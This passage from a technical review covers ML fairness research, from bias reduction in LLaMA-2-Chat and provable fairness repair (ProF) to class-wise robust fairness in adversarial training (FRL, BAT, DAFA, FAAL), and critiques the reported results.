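On LLaMA-2-Chat 7B, the bias scores fell by an average of 84.42% for questions with enough context and 80.36% for ambiguous ones. For religion, the scores fell from 10.14% to −1.19% with enough context and from 9.68% to −1.29% on ambiguous questions. The negative scores mean a slight bias against the stereotype. The best competing method, which fine-tunes the model on text with the social groups swapped, reduced the scores by about 63% and 42%. On the other three models, the researchers report average reductions of 78.25% and 88.62% for the three attributes with the worst bias.

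Because the method aims for equality, it can correct bias in either direction. Instructing the model to avoid stereotypes sometimes made bias worse. On ambiguous questions about disability, the 7B model already leaned slightly against the stereotype, and the instruction moved its score from −1.69% to −9.25%.

Preparing Fairness Mediator took 2.28 minutes on average for the 13B model, compared with 907.70 minutes for fine-tuning. However, the repaired model took 0.152 seconds to answer a question instead of 0.050. Its accuracy on BBQ also fell by 3.63%, which the researchers attribute to overcorrection. For example, when asked who is good at maths, the model may answer "the girl" even if the context establishes that it is the boy.

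Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, stayed exactly the same in every subject category for all four models. The researchers credit the early stopping rule, which leaves neutral questions alone. The identical scores are a little surprising, because the algorithm as printed adds random noise to the activations before it first checks whether they need correcting.

The right size of intervention differs between attributes. The researchers chose it for each attribute using 10% of that attribute's BBQ questions, which probably helped their scores on that benchmark. They also picked each answer by comparing the probabilities of the three options, so these scores don't show how much bias remains when the models write freely.

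### Repairs with a proof

None of the methods so far guarantees fairness, so a repaired network can pass every test and still discriminate against the next applicant. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with ProF, which takes a set of records and proves that the repaired network treats each one the same whatever its protected attributes.

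ProF uses interval bounds, which track the range of values each neuron could take across all versions of a record. Ma and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that has a protected input x₁ between 0 and 8 and another input x₂ between −1 and 1. Two neurons compute x₁ + 6x₂ and x₁ − 6x₂ and replace negative results with zero, so their activations h₁ and h₂ both lie between 0 and 14. The output is 1 − 0.1h₁ − 0.1h₂, and the decision is favourable if the output is zero or more. These intervals give an output range of −1.8 to 1, so the decision could be favourable or unfavourable.

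These bounds are safe but too wide. The output can reach −1.8 only if both neurons are at 14, but one reaches 14 only when x₂ = 1 and the other only when x₂ = −1. The true minimum is −0.6. A repair based on the wide range would change the network more than necessary, so ProF also tracks how each neuron depends on the inputs.

ProF first retrains every layer except the last to narrow the ranges, using a small sample of training data to preserve accuracy. An optimisation program then looks for the smallest change to the last layer that puts the whole range for each record on one side of zero. Any solution it finds is proof that the repair works for those records.

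In the experiments, the guarantee covered 100 records at a time. The networks discriminated on 1 to 42 of these records before repair and on none afterwards. For other records, Ma and colleagues could only measure the repair's effect. Across nine combinations of dataset and attribute, the share of discriminatory records in the full datasets fell from 10.56% to 0.43% on average, with an average accuracy loss of 2.27 percentage points. Tools that search for discriminatory instances also found far fewer in most cases. The exception was Adult with race, where GRFT still found 74% as many as before the repair.

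The paper does not compare ProF with Faire. It compares ProF with retraining on flipped records, an older neuron repair method called CARE, and the repair method of Quan and colleagues. Quan's method did better than Faire in its own team's tests and worse than ProF in this paper's tests. This suggests that ProF would also do better than Faire, but the two teams used different networks.

Entering the same gender for everyone before the application reaches the network is a much easier way to get the basic guarantee, and it works for every possible record. Ma and colleagues don't test this option, so it is unclear what ProF gains over it in accuracy.

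The case for ProF is stronger under a looser definition of similarity, which Ma and colleagues also tested. Two people in Adult count as similar even if their weekly working hours differ by one, so hiding the protected attribute no longer guarantees them the same decision. ProF again removed all discrimination on the chosen records, and reduced the share in the full datasets from 6.68% to 0.52%. In *Efficient Counterexample-Guided Fairness Verification and Repair of Neural Networks*, Fayyazi, Xiao and colleagues combine proof with neuron repair more closely. Their tool, FaVeR, repeatedly searches for highly sensitive neurons and adjusts their weights to enforce individual fairness.

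## Why does adversarial training leave some classes worse off, and can it be balanced?

Adversarial training creates gaps between classes even when the training data contain the same number of pictures of each. Han Xu and colleagues measured these gaps in clean and robust error on CIFAR-10 in *To be Robust or to be Fair*. Clean error is the share of unaltered test pictures that the network gets wrong, and robust error is the share it gets wrong when a PGD attack can alter each picture slightly.

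| Class | Clean error, ordinary training | Clean error, adversarial training | Robust error, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 82.7% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 40.8% |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 34.3% |

After ordinary training, the attack succeeded on every picture. Adversarial training gave all four classes some protection, but cats gained the least and lost the most accuracy on unaltered pictures. Xu and colleagues saw similar gaps with another dataset, a larger network and other kinds of robust training.

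They explain the effect with two bell-shaped classes, one more spread out than the other. Suppose a classifier sorts pictures by a single number. The easy class centres on −2 with a standard deviation of 1, and the hard class centres on 2 with a standard deviation of 2. The best cutoff is −0.34, which misclassifies 12.1% of the hard class and 4.8% of the easy one. If an attacker can move every picture by up to 1 towards the other class, the classifier must be trained as if the centres were −1 and 1, and the best cutoff moves to 0.24. On unaltered pictures, the hard class's error then rises to 18.9% and the easy class's falls to 1.3%.

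The cutoff moves because the attack pushes the classes closer together, and cutting into the compact class then causes more errors than cutting into the spread-out one. The proof covers only two classes and a straight boundary. It shows that adversarial training can sacrifice accuracy on a hard class, but the cat class in real image data may lose accuracy for other reasons too.

### The first remedy and its cost

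Xu and colleagues proposed Fair Robust Learning (FRL), which starts from an adversarially trained network and repeatedly measures each class's error on held-out images. If a class's error exceeds the average by more than a tolerance of 5 or 7 percentage points, FRL gives that class more weight in training ("reweight"). It can also train the class against stronger attacks, raising the perturbation limit from 8/255 to as much as 16/255 ("remargin"). Reweighting alone wasn't enough, because giving more weight to deer images that the network misclassified only under attack reduced those errors but raised the clean error on deer.

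With both parts and the 5-point tolerance, the worst class's robust error fell from 82.7% to 69.5%, while average clean error rose from 15.5% to 17.0%. The researchers attribute the rise to the stronger attacks, since training against large alterations tends to hurt accuracy on unaltered pictures. Balancing the classes could also raise the error more directly. In the example above, moving the cutoff back would help the hard class but cause more mistakes on the easy one.

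Sun and colleagues object that FRL also lowers average robustness, but their own numbers only partly support this. With the 7-point tolerance, FRL's average robust error was 51.26%, compared with 52.90% for standard adversarial training, and they describe this improvement as a loss. Later evidence supports their objection. *Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) retested FRL on a larger network with AutoAttack, a stronger combination of several attacks. The worst class's robust error fell from 75.6% to 66.9%, but average robust error rose from 47.5% to 53.0%.

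### Two imbalances

Sun and colleagues suspected that adversarial training leaves some classes worse off because of how it generates its examples. They tested this by attacking an adversarially trained ResNet-18, a common image network.

The first was the average number of small attack steps needed to make the network misclassify a picture from each class. The researchers call differences in this number between classes a source-class fairness problem. Classes whose pictures were misclassified after fewer steps also had lower robust accuracy. This correlation is almost automatic, because a class whose pictures are misclassified early will have more errors by the end of the attack. The researchers describe the step count as robust accuracy added up over the course of the attack.

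The second was which wrong answers the attacks produced. The model mistook altered pictures for some classes much more often than for others. Sun and colleagues call this imbalance a problem of target-class fairness. The classes most often predicted by mistake tended to be the least robust.

All this evidence is correlational and comes from ten classes. A third factor, such as similarity between classes, could produce both patterns. If cats look like dogs, an attack needs only a few steps to make the model classify a cat as a dog, and the model will often classify attacked dogs as cats.

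### How balance adversarial training works

Balance adversarial training (BAT) tries to correct both imbalances. For each training picture, it does the following:

1. It adds a little random noise and checks the network's answer.
2. As long as the answer is correct, it takes another PGD step, up to a maximum of ten.
3. It stops at the first wrong answer and keeps two versions of the picture: the last one that the network classified correctly, xᶜ, and the first one that it misclassified, xᵃ.
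4. It trains the network on both versions.

The network might misclassify a cat after two steps and a car after nine, so cats face weaker attacks than cars during training. If it still classifies a picture correctly after all ten steps, xᵃ is the final version. Sun and colleagues reason that very strong alterations are hard to learn from, while examples near the decision boundary are about equally hard for every class. By contrast, FRL's remargin gives stronger attacks to classes the network does poorly on.

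The source-class loss adapts TRADES, a popular form of adversarial training. TRADES has one term for correct answers on unaltered pictures and another for keeping those answers stable under attack:

TRADES loss = CE(f(x), y) + β KL(f(x) ‖ f(x + δ))

CE is cross-entropy, which is small when the network gives the correct class y a high probability. KL is the KL divergence, here between the network's predictions before and after the attack. A larger β gives more weight to robustness. BAT uses its two boundary versions instead:

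L_source = Σᵢ [ CE(f(xᵢᶜ), yᵢ) + β KL(f(xᵢ) ‖ f(xᵢᵃ)) ]

The target-class loss pulls the predictions on both versions towards the uniform distribution U, which gives every class the same probability:

L_target = Σᵢ [ KL(U ‖ f(xᵢᶜ)) + KL(U ‖ f(xᵢᵃ)) ]

The total loss is L_source + αL_target, where α sets the weight of L_target. With ten classes, a prediction of 91% "cat" and 1% for each other class has a divergence from uniform of 1.85, compared with 0.45 for a prediction of 55% "cat" and 5% for each other class. L_target therefore penalises confidence near the decision boundary.

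Penalising confidence doesn't necessarily balance the target classes of attacks. If the network gives "cat" 10.9% and every other class 9.9% on every attacked picture, the target-class loss is almost zero, but the network still labels every attacked picture "cat".

### The borrowed lemma

Sun and colleagues support the second term with a lemma that they credit to Du and Wu's *Robust Fairness-aware Learning Under Sample Selection Bias* (2021). That paper is about social groups. Its problem is how to keep the demographic parity gap small when the training records are an unrepresentative sample of the population. Because the gap itself is hard to optimise, Du and Wu use a stand-in, the covariance between the protected attribute a and the distance d from the decision boundary:

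C = (1/n) Σᵢ (aᵢ − ā) d(xᵢ)

If men and women are on average equally far on the "approve" side, C is zero. BAT's version replaces aᵢ with δᵢ, the change the attack makes to an image.

This substitution doesn't work very well. The attribute a is a single number that puts a person in one of two groups. For a CIFAR-10 picture, δ is a list of 3,072 changes to colour values and doesn't define groups whose rates of favourable predictions could differ. Sun and colleagues then argue that boundary versions have alterations closer to the average, which makes the penalty smaller. At most, this supports training on boundary versions. Du and Wu's paper has no term that pulls predictions towards a uniform distribution, and Sun and colleagues don't derive one from the covariance. The case for the target-class loss therefore rests on experiments.

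### What the experiments found

Sun and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on three datasets and attacked them with 20 steps of PGD. These are the error rates on CIFAR-10:

| Method | Clean, average | Clean, worst class | Robust, average | Robust, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 13.43% | 31.40% | 52.90% | 81.20% |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 12.82% | 27.80% | 51.73% | 79.70% |
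| TRADES, β = 6 | 15.79% | 36.30% | 47.39% | 73.80% |
| FRL, 5-point tolerance | 14.79% | 26.90% | 53.55% | 80.60% |
| FRL, 7-point tolerance | 15.10% | 27.50% | 51.26% | 76.20% |
| BAT | 12.91% | 25.90% | 44.48% | 70.30% |

BAT did best on every measure except average clean error, where TRADES with β = 1 was 0.09 points lower. But the network trained with BAT still misclassified about 70% of attacked images from its worst class.

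According to the abstract, worst-class accuracy improves by 5 to 10 points. That is about right on CIFAR-10 against standard training and FRL, but the gain over the better TRADES setting is only 3.5 points. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes with 100 test pictures each, the worst class's robust error fell from 97% for the best competing methods to 94%, a gain of three pictures. On ImageNette, a small set of larger photographs, it fell from 81.0% to 80.1%. The table doesn't include the spread between training runs, and this 0.9-point difference could easily be noise.

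FRL also did much worse here than in its own paper, where the worst class's robust error was 69.5% or 70.2%, depending on the tolerance. BAT's 70.3% is no better than those figures. The two teams used slightly different networks but got similar results for standard adversarial training, so FRL may have been badly tuned in the rerun.

Removing parts of BAT gives a clearer idea of what each one does:

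| Version, on CIFAR-10 | Clean, average | Clean, worst class | Robust, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-class loss only | 15.01% | 28.80% | 73.90% |
| Uniform term on xᶜ only | 16.74% | 30.80% | 74.50% |
| Uniform term on xᵃ only | 17.46% | 36.20% | 70.30% |
| Full BAT | 12.91% | 25.90% | 70.30% |
| Full-length attacks in the source-class loss | 16.65% | 40.80% | 77.70% |

The source-class loss alone gives the same worst-class robustness as TRADES, with better clean accuracy. The whole gain in worst-class robustness comes from the uniform term on xᵃ, the part of the method with the weakest theoretical support. Strangely, applying the uniform term to either version alone raises average clean error, while applying it to both lowers that error by two points. The trade-off Sun and colleagues describe between clean and robust accuracy doesn't explain why applying the term to both versions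 works better than applying it to either one.

Friendly adversarial training, an earlier method, also stops attacks early and trains on the least wrong adversarial example it can find. In Sun and colleagues' test, its worst-class robust error was 83.2%.

In another experiment, Sun and colleagues tested whether the classes themselves are the problem by removing birds, cats, deer and dogs from CIFAR-10 and repeating standard adversarial training. The worst class's robust error fell from 81.20% to 49.28%, according to the paper's preprint. Removing four easy classes (cars, frogs, ships and trucks) barely lowered it, to 80.52%. So the high worst-class error comes mostly from a few classes. But the experiment can't show whether these classes are hard in themselves or hard because they resemble each other, since removing the four animals also removes most of the lookalikes.

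### A stronger attack

The main results for BAT use only PGD, with AutoAttack left to a supplement. That matters because a network can resist one attack without being robust in general. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *DAFA*, ran each method's original code and tested the networks with adaptive auto attack, which is much harder to resist than plain PGD. They averaged three training runs. Converted from accuracy to error, their CIFAR-10 results are:

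| Method | Clean, average | Clean, worst class | Robust, average | Robust, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, β = 6 | 18.0% | 34.3% | 50.2% | 78.7% |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 12.2% | 25.3% | 56.3% | 84.0% |
| FRL | 17.0% | 28.1% | 55.3% | 74.2% |
| BAT | 12.8% | 26.0% | 54.1% | 82.2% |
| DAFA | 18.4% | 32.1% | 51.0% | 69.5% |

The worst class did worse under BAT than under plain TRADES with β = 6. The same happened on CIFAR-100 (99.8% error against 98.7%) and on STL-10, another ten-class image dataset (96.8% against 92.3%).

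Lee and colleagues were promoting a competing method, but bad tuning is unlikely to explain their results for BAT. Their BAT networks had almost exactly the clean errors that Sun and colleagues reported, 12.8% on average and 26.0% for the worst class, and the result held when they trained all the methods on a common schedule. The main difference is the attack they used, which gave an average robust error about 3 points higher for TRADES and almost 10 points higher for BAT than Sun and colleagues found with PGD. The uniform term may explain the larger increase for BAT. It makes the network less confident near the boundary, which can leave PGD with poor gradients to follow even though adversarial examples exist nearby.

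In this test, BAT looks a lot like TRADES with β = 1. It improves clean accuracy, including for the worst class, by reducing robustness. That tradeoff could suit some users, but it doesn't solve the robust fairness problem.

### Similar classes

Lee and colleagues also have a better explanation for the weak classes. They trained one network on cats and four other animals, and another on the same cat pictures and four kinds of vehicle. Cats were the least robust class in the first network and the most robust in the second. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed only the other classes. The result also fits the removal experiment, and it suggests that both of BAT's imbalances come from similarity between classes.

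Their method, distance-aware fair adversarial training (DAFA), shifts training effort between similar classes. It first trains normally for 70 rounds and records how much probability the network gives to each wrong class. Suppose that on pictures of cats, the network gives "dog" an average of 20% and "ship" 2%, and that cats are the hardest of the three classes. In the simplest version, DAFA moves 0.20 of weight from dogs to cats and 0.02 from ships to cats. Each class's weight then scales its classification loss and its attack limit ε.

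DAFA reduced the worst class's robust error by about 9 points compared with TRADES, and average robust error rose by less than one point. Most of the gain came from the loss weights. In standard adversarial training, which trains only on attacked images, changing ε alone made the worst class less robust, so this part of the method doesn't help in every kind of training.

### Other methods

Zhang and colleagues let an optimiser choose the class weights. Their method, fairness-aware adversarial learning (FAAL), attacks each batch of pictures and then finds the class weights that make the total loss as large as possible. A limit on how far the weights can move from equal stops it from concentrating on one class. The network then trains on this worst case:

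min over θ of max over q of Σ_c q_c × (loss on attacked pictures of class c), with KL(U, q) ≤ τ

Here q_c is the weight of class c. At τ = 0 all the weights are equal, and the method becomes standard adversarial training.

FAAL can repair an existing network in two rounds of fine-tuning, compared with 80 for FRL. On a large CIFAR-10 network, it reduced the worst class's robust error under AutoAttack from 75.6% to 64.3%, while the average error rose from 47.5% to 49.2%. On a smaller network, its advantage over FRL was small, with worst-class errors of 68.9% for FAAL and 69.3% for FRL in the supplement to *Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning*. On CIFAR-100, no method in the paper got the worst-class error below 97%. Zhang and colleagues describe BAT but don't compare FAAL with it.

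More recent methods mostly still use weights and penalties. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) derives a formula for the worst-case class weights, so training doesn't need a separate search for them. *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* (2025) gives a theoretical bound on the worst class's robust error and adds a penalty based on the table of which classes the network confuses under attack.

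Other methods use distillation, in which a small network learns from the predictions of a larger one. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) varies the confidence of the teaching labels from class to class, whereas BAT pushes predictions for all classes equally towards uniform. *FERD* (2025) is designed to make robustness fairer when the original training data are unavailable.

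*GF-Score* (2026) calculates certified robustness scores for each class of a trained model without running any attacks, so its results don't depend on choosing a strong enough attack.
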